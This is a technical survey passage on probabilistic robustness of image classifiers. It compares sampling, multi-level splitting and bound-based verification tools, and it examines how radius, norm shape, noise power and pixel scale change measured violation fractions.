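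*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* searches over distributions of perturbations for an unfavourable one. How strict the measure is depends on which distributions are allowed. If only the uniform distribution is allowed, the result is 1 − v, and if a distribution may put all its weight on one point, the result is worst-case robustness. In their conference slides, Wang, Zhang and colleagues report about 91% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, but a figure like this is hard to interpret without a description of the allowed distributions.

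Olivier and Raj still use an attacker that searches, but they restrict where it can search. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is the average size the search region must reach before it contains a violation. For L2 perturbations of length ε, they pick a random direction, use PGD to find the smallest angle around it within which the attack succeeds, and average that angle over 100 directions. For L∞ perturbations, they start from a random corner of the box and count how many input values, taken in random order, the attacker has to control to succeed.

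They computed sparsity for 1,000 vulnerable CIFAR-10 test images per network:

| ResNet-18 | Accuracy under attack, L2 | L2 sparsity | Accuracy under attack, L∞ | L∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0% | 0.180 radians (10°) | 0% | 57 of 3,072 values |
| PGD training | 67.3% | 0.553 radians (32°) | 47.19% | 277 of 3,072 values |

An attacker can typically break the standard network by controlling fewer than 2% of the values and leaving the rest to chance. PGD training raises the required share to 9%, even on images that it does not fully protect.

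Olivier and Raj introduced sparsity to estimate how many perturbations break a network, because violations within an L2 ball are too rare to count by random sampling. For a flat boundary, however, L2 sparsity measures how far an attacker must turn from a random direction to reach a violation. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the attacker's best one, so this angle is about arcsin(d/ε), where d is the distance to the nearest violation. With their ε of 0.5, the two averages in the table correspond to distances of 0.09 and 0.26. The corresponding violation fractions, about 10^-23 and 10^-217, are too small to measure by plain sampling, but the angles are easy to tell apart.

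L∞ sparsity is an equally uncertain guide to volume. If violations were scattered at random over the corners of the box, a sparsity of 57 would mean about one corner in 10^17 violates the property, because 57 values with two settings each give 2^57 corners to search. For an equal-weight linear classifier, the same sparsity means about 18% of corners violate it. Olivier and Raj acknowledge that sparsity reflects the size of the violating set only if the violations are spread evenly, and that two networks are comparable only if their violating regions have similar local radii.

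Olivier and Raj also used sparsity to re-examine defences that strong attacks had reduced to 0% accuracy. JPEG compression raised L∞ sparsity from 57 to 81 but lowered L2 sparsity slightly. They take the first result as evidence of some real protection, which accuracy under attack could not show. Sparsity is harder to interpret when comparing strong defences. One large network had 65.83% accuracy under L∞ attack but a sparsity of only 202, against 277 for the PGD-trained ResNet-18. They suggest that better training first protects the images with few violations, which then drop out of the average, leaving the most vulnerable ones.

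## What can volume-based tools establish about image-scale networks?

Random sampling almost never finds a violation close to an image, so Olivier and Raj measured angles instead. Several tools nevertheless certify claims about the violation fraction v of networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Some prove that v is below a limit, while others support such a limit only with a stated confidence. One tool even infers from samples that the region contains no violation.

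### How far plain sampling reaches

Suppose that N inputs drawn at random from the region all satisfy the property. If v were θ or more, the chance of this would be at most (1 − θ)^N. For small θ, that chance is no more than δ if

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / θ.

If N samples contain no violations, we can state with confidence 1 − δ that v is below θ. For θ = 10^-9 and 99% confidence, N is 4.6 billion, regardless of the dimension n. Raising the confidence to 99.99% only doubles N, but dividing θ by ten multiplies N by ten.

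Whether 4.6 billion runs are practical depends on the network. Webb and colleagues ran 5 billion samples through a small MNIST network in about twenty minutes. With a DenseNet, a much deeper image network with about 2 million parameters, 5 million samples took about an hour, and at that speed 4.6 billion would take 38 days. PROVERO, the sampling tool that produced the adversarial hardness measurements, used a threshold of 10^-3 on ImageNet networks.

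For each threshold θ, the last two columns of the next table give the distance to the nearest violation for a linear classifier that weights all inputs equally and has v = θ in an L∞ box of radius ε. Because such a classifier exists, showing that v ≤ θ does not by itself rule out a violation at that distance.

| Threshold θ | Clean samples for 99% confidence | Nearest violation, n = 784 | Nearest violation, n = 3,072 |
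|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 0.034ε | 0.017ε |
| 10^-4 | 46,000 | 0.077ε | 0.039ε |
| 10^-9 | 4.6 billion | 0.12ε | 0.062ε |
| 10^-109 | 4.6 × 10^109 | 0.44ε | 0.23ε |

Increasing the number of samples from 46,000 to 4.6 billion raises the distance for an MNIST-sized input only from 0.077ε to 0.12ε. A certificate that excludes violations out to a large part of the radius would need fractions far smaller than plain sampling can establish.

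### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multi-level splitting reaches much smaller fractions by climbing towards the violations in stages. It uses the score s, which is zero or positive for a violating input, and a series of rising levels that ends at zero. The fraction is then a product,

v = P₁ · P₂ · … · P_K,

where P_k is the probability that an input reaches level k if it has already reached level k − 1. Each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest sample. The version used by Webb and colleagues works as follows:

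1. Draw N inputs from the input model and calculate their scores.
2. Set the level so that a share ρ of the inputs reach it. If this level would be above zero, set it to zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate of v by the share of inputs that reach the level.
4. If the estimate is now below a chosen cut-off, stop and report zero.
5. Discard the inputs below the level and draw N copies at random from the rest.
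6. Move each copy by M small random steps. With a uniform input model, accept a step only if the new input is still in the region and still reaches the level. This turns the duplicates into a varied sample again.
7. Return to step 2 with the new inputs, unless the level has reached zero.

With ρ = 0.1, the estimate falls by a factor of ten per round, so a fraction of 10^-20 takes about 20 rounds. If N is 10,000 and M is 1,000, each round needs 10 million runs of the network, or 200 million in total. Plain sampling would need about 10^20 runs to find one violation. Webb and colleagues added the cut-off in step 4 because the standard algorithm would never stop on a network without violations.

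Their clearest test used the 500 properties of the car-collision network, because formal verification had already settled all of them. Splitting returned zero for all 328 properties without a counterexample and found a violation for each of the others. A typical run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Where violations were common enough for both methods to measure, the two estimates agreed closely.

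They then measured fractions in L∞ boxes around images. The smallest estimates in the table are approximate because they come from plots.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | two hidden layers of 256 units | two hidden layers of 256 units | DenseNet |
| Inputs per round, N | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Most random steps per copy, M | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Smallest estimate | about 10^-20 | about 10^-15 | about 10^-8 |
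| Time per estimate, splitting | a few minutes | a few minutes | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Plain samples for comparison | 5 billion | 5 billion | 5 million |

The estimates matched plain sampling wherever plain sampling found enough violations. Smaller fractions could not be checked independently, and the evidence for those estimates is that they stabilized as the number of steps, M, increased. This took longer with more inputs. On MNIST, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy. On CIFAR-10, estimates with 100 steps differed from those with 2,000 by several orders of magnitude for the rarest violations. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results, but they could still share a systematic error, because too few steps can bias every run in the same direction.

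### An upper bound on the share of robust images

Webb and colleagues also compared splitting with a method by Wong and Kolter that can prove an image robust. The method builds a convex shape that contains every output the network could produce from inputs in the box, then checks the worst point in the shape. If that point satisfies the property, the box contains no adversarial example. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the shape may also contain outputs the network never produces. The share of images the method certifies is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust.

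For the comparison, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 100 epochs in the ordinary way, then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's robust training, gradually raising the training radius from 0.01 to 0.1. At several stages, they ran splitting on 50 test images with radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, treating fractions below e^-250 (about 10^-109) as zero.

The share of images with an estimate of zero is an upper bound on the share of robust images. An image with no violations in the box always gets an estimate of zero, but so does an image whose violations are too rare or too hard to find. The true share lies between this bound and Wong and Kolter's lower bound.

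According to the splitting estimates, the network was already robust for most images at radius 0.1 before any robust training. Training improved robustness at 0.2, but at 0.3 robustness began to decline after about 20 epochs. Wong and Kolter's method could not check most of these estimates because it ran out of GPU memory throughout training at 0.2 and 0.3, and before epoch 32 at 0.1.

The claim about the network before robust training therefore relies only on splitting, and it depends heavily on the cut-off. According to the table of thresholds, an equal-weight classifier with a violation at 0.45ε would count as robust, even though an attacker at radius 0.1 could break it with less than half the allowed perturbation.

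Lowering the cut-off can make the upper bound as tight as one likes, as Webb and colleagues point out, but only if splitting finds the violations. When the algorithm stops at step 4, we know only that its final *estimate* would have been below the cut-off. The true fraction could still be larger. Since the surviving copies are those with the highest scores, they can collect around a peak that never reaches zero and miss a pocket of violations surrounded by low scores. A positive estimate is more reliable evidence because it comes with actual violating inputs, which prove that the image is not robust.

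They acknowledge that an adversary may exploit counterexamples that splitting misses because their total probability is below the cut-off or exactly zero under the input model. With a continuous network and a uniform input model, the cut-off is the more serious problem, since a violating fraction of exactly zero would be almost as good as a proof. With other input models, whole regions that an attacker could use may have probability zero.

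*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) provides some of the missing error guarantees. It also uses splitting, but as a hypothesis test that counts a network as locally robust if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level. The test's guarantees hold for a finite number of samples, whereas many guarantees for such simulations hold only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Tit, Furon and Rousset report that the method needs few runs of the network, even when the network is large.

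### Proving a limit on the fraction

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) avoids sampling error by deriving a proof from the linear bounds that worst-case verifiers already calculate. A network's margin, the score of the right class minus that of a chosen wrong class, is a complicated function of the input. Verifiers such as CROWN find a linear function A·x + b that is never above the margin in the box. Wherever this function is positive, the network does not choose that wrong class.

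Let μ be the value of the linear function at the clean input, and suppose μ is positive. A worst-case proof requires

μ > ε(|A₁| + … + |A_n|).

For random noise, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays from its average. If each input value changes independently by at most ε and is as likely to rise as to fall, then

v ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²(A₁² + … + A_n²))).

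Uniform noise in a box satisfies these conditions. For a linear classifier with 784 equal weights, proving v ≤ 10^-4 this way allows a radius 6.5 times as large as a worst-case proof does. With 3,072 equal weights, the radius is 12.9 times as large.

The gains on neural networks were much smaller. Weng and colleagues required a 99.99% probability of keeping the right class and averaged the certified radius over ten images. The radius rose from 0.0316 to 0.0556 (76%) for an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units, and from 0.00228 to 0.00264 (16%) for a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units. Lowering the required probability to 5% increased the CIFAR-10 radius only to 0.00265. Permitting more violations hardly helps because the linear functions have to hold over the whole box and become looser as it grows.

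Two details weaken these results. According to the description of the experiment, the noise in each pixel stays within the worst-case radius, where the verifier has already ruled out every violation. If so, the larger radii add nothing to the worst-case guarantee, although the inequality is sound. For Gaussian noise, Weng and colleagues choose a standard deviation of at most a third of the radius, so that 99.7% of the noise should fall inside the box, but that percentage applies to a single input value. If the noise in 784 pixels is independent, only 12% of noisy images have every pixel within three standard deviations, and for 3,072 values the share is 0.02%. A linear bound that holds only inside such a box does not cover the noisy images outside it.

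*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) tightens the linear bounds by dividing the problem into cases. A rectified linear unit is linear once the sign of its input is known, so BaB-prob picks a unit whose input sign is uncertain and creates one branch for each sign. For each branch, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input falls in that branch and satisfies the property. The sums of these bounds across all branches bound the overall probability. BaB-prob keeps splitting the branch with the widest gap between its bounds until the overall bounds show whether the probability is at least a threshold η. Wang and Tsiotras prove that this always terminates with the right answer if the probabilities are exact.

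They tested it with Gaussian noise of small covariance, η = 0.95 and a limit of 120 seconds per problem. The table gives the share of problems solved by the better of its two versions, by a reimplementation of PROVEN, and by PV, an earlier tool that splits the input region instead of the signs of the units.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
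| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 hidden layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, competition benchmark | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |

Dividing up the inputs works better for the five-input aircraft networks, while splitting on signs works better for images. The rates count all decisions, including decisions that the network fails the threshold, so 100% does not mean that every image was robust.

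BaB-prob's certificates are statistical in practice because Wang and Tsiotras estimate each branch's probability by sampling. Calculating it exactly takes too long when the Gaussian noise has many dimensions. The confidence level exceeds 99.99% on nearly all problems. But by the formula for plain sampling, 180 samples without a violation are enough to show with 99.99% confidence that v is below 5%. Plain sampling needs more runs if v is close to 5%, but it works for any network, including convolutional ones. At this threshold, the main benefit of BaB-prob would be a proof, which its image experiments do not provide.

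### From samples to a claim about every input

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, aim for a stronger conclusion. Their tool, PT-LiRPA, is meant to show with at least 99% confidence that an L∞ box contains no violation. A worst-case verifier computes its linear bounds from the range of values that each unit can receive. It overestimates these ranges, and the errors build up from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA instead draws uniform samples from the box, records the smallest and largest value at each unit and widens this range by a correction. The verifier then continues as usual with these ranges, which are narrower than the overestimated ones.

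With 350,000 samples per calculation and ten images per network, the average certified radius for a three-layer MNIST network rose from 0.031 with CROWN to 0.067 with PT-LiRPA. For a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units, the radius rose from 0.0024 to 0.0087, and total certification time rose from 26 to 82 seconds. Marzari and colleagues also list radii from PROVEN, which they present as another method with at least 99% confidence. But PROVEN's percentage is the share of perturbations that leave the answer unchanged, whereas PT-LiRPA's is the confidence that no perturbation changes it.

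By the formula for plain sampling, 350,000 samples show with 99% confidence that a unit falls below its smallest observed value on at most 0.0013% of the box, but not how far below it falls. For a unit that averages the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the largest fall in 350,000 samples is typically about 0.1ε, while the largest possible fall is ε. Marzari and colleagues derive one bound on this gap from the network's steepness, but concede that it can become too loose in high dimensions. They correct for the gap with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the most extreme observations by assuming that the tail of the distribution has a particular shape.

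In one test, on an image and a two-layer MNIST network, the output ranges from PT-LiRPA contained the exact ranges for all ten classes and were narrower than those of a standard verifier. But the correction can be too small. For a toy network with two inputs, the corrected estimate of the maximum output from 10,000 samples was 18.83, while the true maximum is 18.89. Marzari and colleagues give this as a reason to combine sampled ranges with linear bounds rather than rely on sampling alone.

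The stated confidence is also hard to reconcile with the size of the corrections. If each end of a range is wrong with probability at most p, the confidence for a network with m units is at least 1 − 2mp. With p = 0.01, the corrections averaged about 8% of the smallest observed value, but for 1,000 units this bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Reaching 99% would require p = 0.000005, which would make the corrections about 2,000 times as large under the paper's correction formula. Ranges that wide could hardly be tighter than those of a worst-case verifier.

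Even with a sound correction for each unit, the conclusion would depend on the assumption about the tail. A network can have violations in a corner that fills 10^-1020 of an MNIST box, and we cannot tell it from a network without violations by using 350,000 samples.

### Boxes with a known probability

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove both a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a network's output is safe. They divide the input space into boxes aligned with the Gaussian distribution of the inputs, so that each box's probability is easy to calculate. They then use CROWN to try to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is the lower limit, and one minus the total for the boxes proved unsafe is the upper limit. To place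 the cuts well, the tool samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and fits a regression tree, which divides the space into boxes by repeated yes-or-no splits.

For nine aircraft networks with five inputs, the gap between the limits was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds with parallel computing. A basic version that always halves the longest side of a box had not finished after two hours. For nine-input networks that control a rocket landing, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 points, and the widest interval is of little use. Li and colleagues concede that their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case. Halving each of 784 inputs once would create about 10^236 boxes.

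Among these tools, PROVEN has the smallest claimed bound on the violating fraction for an image network, at 10^-4. Because its certified radius barely depends on the required probability, PROVEN could probably prove much smaller bounds at slightly smaller radii. The table's fraction for plain sampling assumes that none of the 5 billion samples is a violation.

| Method | Largest input dimension | Smallest fraction | Type of guarantee |
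|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3,072 | about 10^-9 | statistical, 99% confidence |
| PROVERO | ImageNet photographs | 10^-3 | statistical, 99% confidence |
| Multi-level splitting | 3,072 | about 10^-15 on CIFAR-10; cut-off of 10^-109 on MNIST | an estimate without an error bound; proves a violation if it finds one |
| PROVEN | 3,072 | 10^-4 | proved for independent, bounded, symmetric noise |
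| BaB-prob | 3,072 | 5% | proved in theory, statistical in the experiments |
| PT-LiRPA | 3,072 for the certified radii | claims that no violation exists | statistical, and dependent on an assumption about tails |
| Probabilistic hulls | 9 | about 1.4%, with 5 inputs | proved for Gaussian inputs |

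## How much does the fraction depend on radius, shape and coordinates?

Before a tool can measure the violation fraction v, someone has to choose the input region's radius, its shape and the scale on which pixel values count as equally spaced. In high dimensions, each choice can change v by many orders of magnitude, even if the network stays the same.

### One more grey level

Researchers usually test CIFAR-10 networks in an L∞ box of radius 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A box of radius 9/255 allows one more step in each direction. A box's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the number of dimensions, so the smaller box fills (8/9)^3,072, or about 10^-157, of the larger one. Even if every image in the smaller box violated the property, those images would add only about 10^-157 to the larger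 box's violating fraction. In five dimensions, the smaller box would fill 55% of the larger one, so a violating fraction of 1% in the larger box would limit the smaller box's fraction to 1.8%.

Real networks are less arbitrary than that, and the half-space model links the two fractions. If v is 10^-15 at radius 0.04, a flat boundary must lie 7.9 noise standard deviations from the clean image. Doubling the radius halves that number to 4.0 and raises v to about 4 × 10^-5, more than 10^10 times its original value.

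Webb and colleagues plotted such curves for individual images, using multi-level splitting to estimate the small fractions. In their MNIST plot, v ranges from 10^-20 to 1 over radii from about 0.25 to 0.45, so it changes roughly tenfold for every 0.01 of radius. In their CIFAR-10 plot, v spans 15 orders of magnitude over radii from 0.04 to 0.08, a factor of about 30 per grey level.

The fraction also rises steeply with radius where violations are common. For a ResNet-18 with standard training on CIFAR-10, *PRBench* reports 97.64% accuracy under uniform noise at radius 0.03 (rounded from 8/255), 76.19% at 0.08, 61.65% at 0.1 and 47.07% at 0.12. So the average v rises from 2.4% to 52.9% among the images that the network classifies correctly without noise. If the noise is symmetric, at most half of an image's noisy copies can fall on the wrong side of a flat boundary, so an average above 50%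 means that at least some of these images have violations in many directions.

### The best network changes with the radius

The next table again converts the scores to shares of all test images, for four versions of the ResNet-18 tested with uniform noise.

| Training | Radius 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
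| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

PGD training is nine points behind standard training at radius 0.03 but ten points ahead at 0.08, and at 0.1 it has also overtaken uniform-noise training. PGD training used a radius of 8/255, so the three larger radii show how well its protection extends beyond the perturbations used in training. Someone who faces only random noise therefore still needs to know how strong it is before choosing a network.

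Model size can produce a similar reversal. *PRBench* includes two vision transformers with standard training, ViT-Small (22 million parameters) and ViT-Base (86 million). By the same calculation, ViT-Base classifies 97.2% of noisy images correctly at radius 0.03, compared with 94.0% for ViT-Small. At radius 0.12, ViT-Small is more accurate, with 81.7% compared with 80.3% for ViT-Base.

### The same radius in three shapes

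The L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to ε, so an attacker can put the whole change on one pixel or spread it over many. A random point in the ball has a root-mean-square length of ε√(2n/((n + 1)(n + 2))), which shrinks as n grows.

| Typical noise length | n = 5 | n = 784 (MNIST) | n = 3,072 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball of radius ε | 0.49ε | 0.050ε | 0.026ε |
| L2 ball of radius ε | 0.85ε | 1.0ε | 1.0ε |
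| L∞ box of radius ε | 1.3ε | 16.2ε | 32ε |

With five inputs, noise drawn from the box is less than three times as long as noise drawn from the L1 ball. For CIFAR-10 it is more than 1,200 times as long, and fractions measured at the same ε in the two shapes are almost unrelated.

A fairer comparison gives each shape the same noise power, which is the average squared change per pixel. When a score adds up small contributions from many pixels, its random change is close to normal, so power is almost the only property of the noise that affects v. To match a CIFAR-10 box of radius 8/255, the L2 ball needs a radius of 1.0 and the L1 ball a radius of 39.

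Regions matched for power still allow an attacker different perturbations. If a classifier weights all 3,072 values equally and has v = 0.1%, its boundary is 0.056 from the clean image in all three matched regions. An attacker moving straight towards the boundary can go up to 1.74 in the box, 1.0 in the L2 ball and 0.71 in the L1 ball, so flipping the answer takes 3%, 6% and 8% of the allowed distance. The L1 ball would also let an attacker change a single pixel value by 39, although the range from black to full brightness is only 1.

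### Does equal radius mean equal noise?

*PRBench* also tests networks with Gaussian noise and with Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. These are the results for the ResNet-18 with standard training:

| Noise | Radius 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 97.64% | 76.19% | 61.65% | 47.07% |
| Gaussian | 96.16% | 61.88% | 44.20% | 30.60% |
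| Laplace | 96.04% | 60.98% | 43.24% | 29.79% |

At radius 0.08, the network loses 14 more points under Gaussian noise than under uniform noise. The difference in power between the two kinds of noise explains this gap better than a particular sensitivity to Gaussian noise does.

The benchmark keeps all noise within the stated radius ε. Its figures are consistent with setting the Gaussian's standard deviation and the Laplace distribution's scale to ε, then clipping larger changes to ε. The root-mean-square change per pixel would then be 0.72ε for Gaussian noise and 0.73ε for Laplace noise, compared with 0.58ε for uniform noise. At radius 0.08, Gaussian noise would therefore have the same power as uniform noise at 0.0995, and Laplace noise the same power as uniform noise at 0.1007. The measured accuracies are 61.88% for Gaussian and 60.98% for Laplace noise at 0.08, and 61.65% for uniform noise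 at 0.1.

The match also holds for the other three networks in the training table. Each one's accuracy under Gaussian noise at 0.08 is within 0.14 points of its accuracy under uniform noise at 0.1. Redrawing the oversized changes instead of cutting them back would make Gaussian noise weaker than uniform noise, so the networks should have been more accurate under Gaussian noise.

So equal radius almost certainly doesn't mean equal noise power in this benchmark, and when the power is equal, the type of noise hardly matters for these networks. The same mismatch probably affects the training comparison. Gaussian-noise training at a nominal 8/255 would expose a network to about 55% more noise power than uniform-noise training, which may largely explain why networks trained that way perform better at large radii.

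### Black pixels can only get brighter

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so part of the box around an image can fall outside the valid range, which the geometry so far has ignored. A black pixel can rise by ε but cannot fall, which halves its range. An all-black image is therefore at a corner of the valid part of its box rather than at the centre.

Ding and colleagues calculated how much volume these limits remove, averaging the logarithm over test images. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the valid region is smaller than the full box by a factor of 2^84, or about 10^25. For MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, the factor at radius 0.3 is 2^720, or about 10^217.

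The lost volume matters less than the shift in the noise. If a program draws only valid values, each pixel of a black image brightens by ε/2 on average, and the average brightness of the whole image rises by almost exactly that amount every time. The worked example from earlier, a classifier that flips when the average input value rises by ε/2, shows the consequence. Let the clean image be all black. There are at least three ways to treat the limit:

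| Treatment of values below black | v, n = 5 | v, n = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow them | 2.5% | about 10^-141 |
| Draw from the full box, then raise them to black | 5.3% | about 10^-90 |
| Draw only valid values | 50% | 50% |

The nearest valid violation is at 0.5ε in every row, but with 784 inputs, a choice made in one line of code determines whether violations are too rare to detect or have a probability of about one half. Webb and colleagues describe a box of radius 1 as filling the whole pixel space, which suggests that they drew only valid values. If so, part of the steepness of their MNIST curve would come from the growing average brightness of the noisy digits.

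The limits on valid inputs affect attacks far less. When Ding and colleagues let PGD leave the valid range, the accuracy of their PGD-trained MNIST network stayed at 95.1%, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 43.2% to 43.0%. The largest change they report is two percentage points, for MNIST with every pixel rounded to black or white. They take this as evidence that adversarial examples lie in particular directions rather than in small pockets scattered through the volume.

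### The same images on a different scale

Suppose a program re-encodes its inputs with a smooth, invertible function T. The volume of a set A then becomes

vol(T(A)) = ∫ |det J(x)| dx, taken over A,

where J is the matrix of T's partial derivatives. If T only shifts each value and multiplies it by a constant, as when a program standardises its colour channels, the determinant is the same everywhere and cancels from v. If T is nonlinear, it stretches some parts of the region more than others, and v changes although the images and the network's answers to them are the same. Polar coordinates, which aircraft networks use for the other plane's position, have this effect too.

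Digital images have at least two natural scales. An image file stores an encoded value p, while the light that reached the sensor is roughly q = p^2.2. The share of images in which every pixel has less than half of the maximum light intensity depends on which scale is used. If all light intensities count equally, the share is 0.5^n for images with n pixels. Half of the maximum intensity corresponds to p = 0.5^(1/2.2), or about 0.73, so if all encoded values count equally, the share is 0.73^n. With five pixels, the two shares are 3.1% and 21%. With 784 pixels, they are about 10^-236 and 10^-107, a factor of about 10^129 apart.

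The choice of scale can change v greatly even in a small box, where the two scales are almost proportional, because small shifts in thousands of pixels add up. For a uniform grey CIFAR-10 image with all encoded values at 0.5 and a radius of 8/255, giving equal weight to light intensity instead of the encoded value shifts the average pixel upwards by only 0.025ε. But the average of 3,072 independent changes has a standard deviation of 0.0104ε, so the shift amounts to 2.4 standard deviations. If a classifier flips when the image gets bright enough and v is 0.1% on the encoded scale, v is 25% on the light scale. For a classifier that flips when the image gets dark enough, v falls from 0.1% to about 2 in 100 million. With five inputs, v for the first classifier would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.13%.

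Whether the region contains a violation doesn't depend on the scale, provided that the region remains the same set of images. In practice, people who change the scale often define a new box in the new scale, and then worst-case results change as well. Ding and colleagues pushed CIFAR-10's pixel values towards 0 and 1 and trained new networks on the result. With standard training, clean accuracy was 95.0% on the original images and 93.3% on a strongly saturated version. With PGD training, accuracy under a PGD attack of radius 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 78.1%. They also found large differences after gamma correction, the power-law adjustment that brightens or darkens a photograph. Distances thus depend on the scale too, but the effect doesn't grow with every added pixel as it does for volumes.

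### An old problem about equal chances

Counting every input equally resembles the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. In 1889, Joseph Bertrand showed that this principle can give several answers to one question. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point of the disc.

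A puzzle about wine and water is closer to the case of pixels. A mixture contains between one and three times as much of one liquid as of the other, but we don't know which there is more of. The probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water is 5/8 if every ratio of wine to water from 1/3 to 3 is equally likely, but 15/16 if every ratio of water to wine in the same range is equally likely. The two ratios carry the same information about the mixture, just as p and q carry the same information about an image.

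The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution that stays the same under the symmetries of the problem. This works well when the symmetries are clear, but for images it can add to the disagreement. A longer exposure multiplies all light intensities by the same factor, and a distribution that stays the same under this change must give equal weight to every doubling of intensity. This gives a third scale, different from the other two.

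Treating v purely as a volume, rather than as an expression of ignorance about the inputs, is consistent and avoids the paradox. But then v = 0.1% can be read as one failure in 1,000 only if some process actually produces inputs uniformly on the chosen scale.

### Which remedies help?

The easiest improvement is to report v at several radii, as *PRBench* does. Its four radii are enough to show both reversals described above, which would not be visible from v at 8/255 alone.

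Reporting the radius at which v crosses a threshold, as in adversarial hardness, summarizes the curve in one number that is much more stable than v. With a flat boundary, tightening the threshold from 10^-3 to 10^-6 reduces this radius by only 35%. However, v can fall as the radius grows. Network A from the two-dimensional comparison has a small pocket of violations near the clean input. Its v exceeds a threshold of 0.5% from radius 0.102 to 0.707 and is below it again at radius 1. It is therefore safer to report the radius of the first crossing than the largest radius at which v is below the threshold.

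Matching noise power would have prevented the misleading 14-point gap between Gaussian and uniform noise, but this method is less reliable when a few inputs dominate the score. If a single pixel has to change by 1.1ε to flip the answer, Gaussian noise clipped to ±ε never flips it, while uniform noise of the same power flips it 6% of the time. For pixels near black or white, the average shift of the noise also has to match.

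Stating the scale and the treatment of pixel limits takes one sentence and makes a result reproducible, but it doesn't justify the choice of scale. The source of the noise sometimes can. Rounding errors in an image file are roughly uniform on the encoded scale, whereas random variation in the light reaching a sensor arises before encoding. If no such process is known, repeating the measurement on a second plausible scale would at least show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of scale. The calculation for the grey image suggests that with thousands of pixels it often will.

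## Do uniformly drawn images resemble anything a network will meet?

In a uniform draw from the whole pixel box, each pixel independently takes any value from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), so the result looks like television static. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, remark that uniformly sampled pixels hardly ever form a meaningful image. Neighbouring pixels in a picture usually have similar values, but two random values differ by at most 0.1 with a probability of only 19%. If we divide a 28 by 28 image into 392 pairs of neighbouring pixels, the chance that all the pairs are this similar is about 10^-283.

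### How much of the box do images fill?

Many researchers think that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a thin set within the pixel box whose dimension k is much smaller than n. Pope and colleagues estimated k from the distances between images. If images form a k-dimensional set, the number of images within a distance t of a given one grows like t^k. Doubling the distance then brings in 4 times as many images for k = 2 and 67 million times as many for k = 26. For each image they took the distances T₁, …, T_m to its m nearest neighbours and used

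1/k ≈ average of ln(T_m / T_j) over j = 1, …, m − 1,

averaged over all images. With 3 neighbours, the estimates of k were 7 for MNIST, 13 for CIFAR-10 and 26 for ImageNet. With 20 neighbours they were 13, 26 and 43.

To test the method on images of known dimension, Pope and colleagues took BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, and fixed all but 10 of the numbers. The estimate settled at around 10, as it should. This check isn't possible for real photographs. The researchers call the manifold hypothesis controversial and note that nobody can be sure a dataset resembles a sample from a manifold. The estimates for photographs also roughly double as the number of neighbours used rises from 3 to 20.

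This uncertainty hardly matters for the volume, because almost any k far below n gives the same answer. We can bound the volume of a tube, the set of all points within a distance r of the manifold:

1. Cover the manifold with balls of radius r. A flat k-dimensional piece of the box needs at most (1 + √n/r)^k of them.
2. Double the radius of each ball. The larger balls now cover the whole tube.
3. Add up their volumes. The box has volume 1, so

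share of the box in the tube ≤ (1 + √n/r)^k · (2r)^n · π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1).

Let r be 1, the length of a change that turns one pixel from black to white or shifts all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.036 each. The table uses the highest estimate of k for each dataset.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Manifold dimension, k | 13 | 26 | 43 |
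| Upper bound on the tube's share of the box | 10^-398 | 10^-2495 | about 10^-251,500 |

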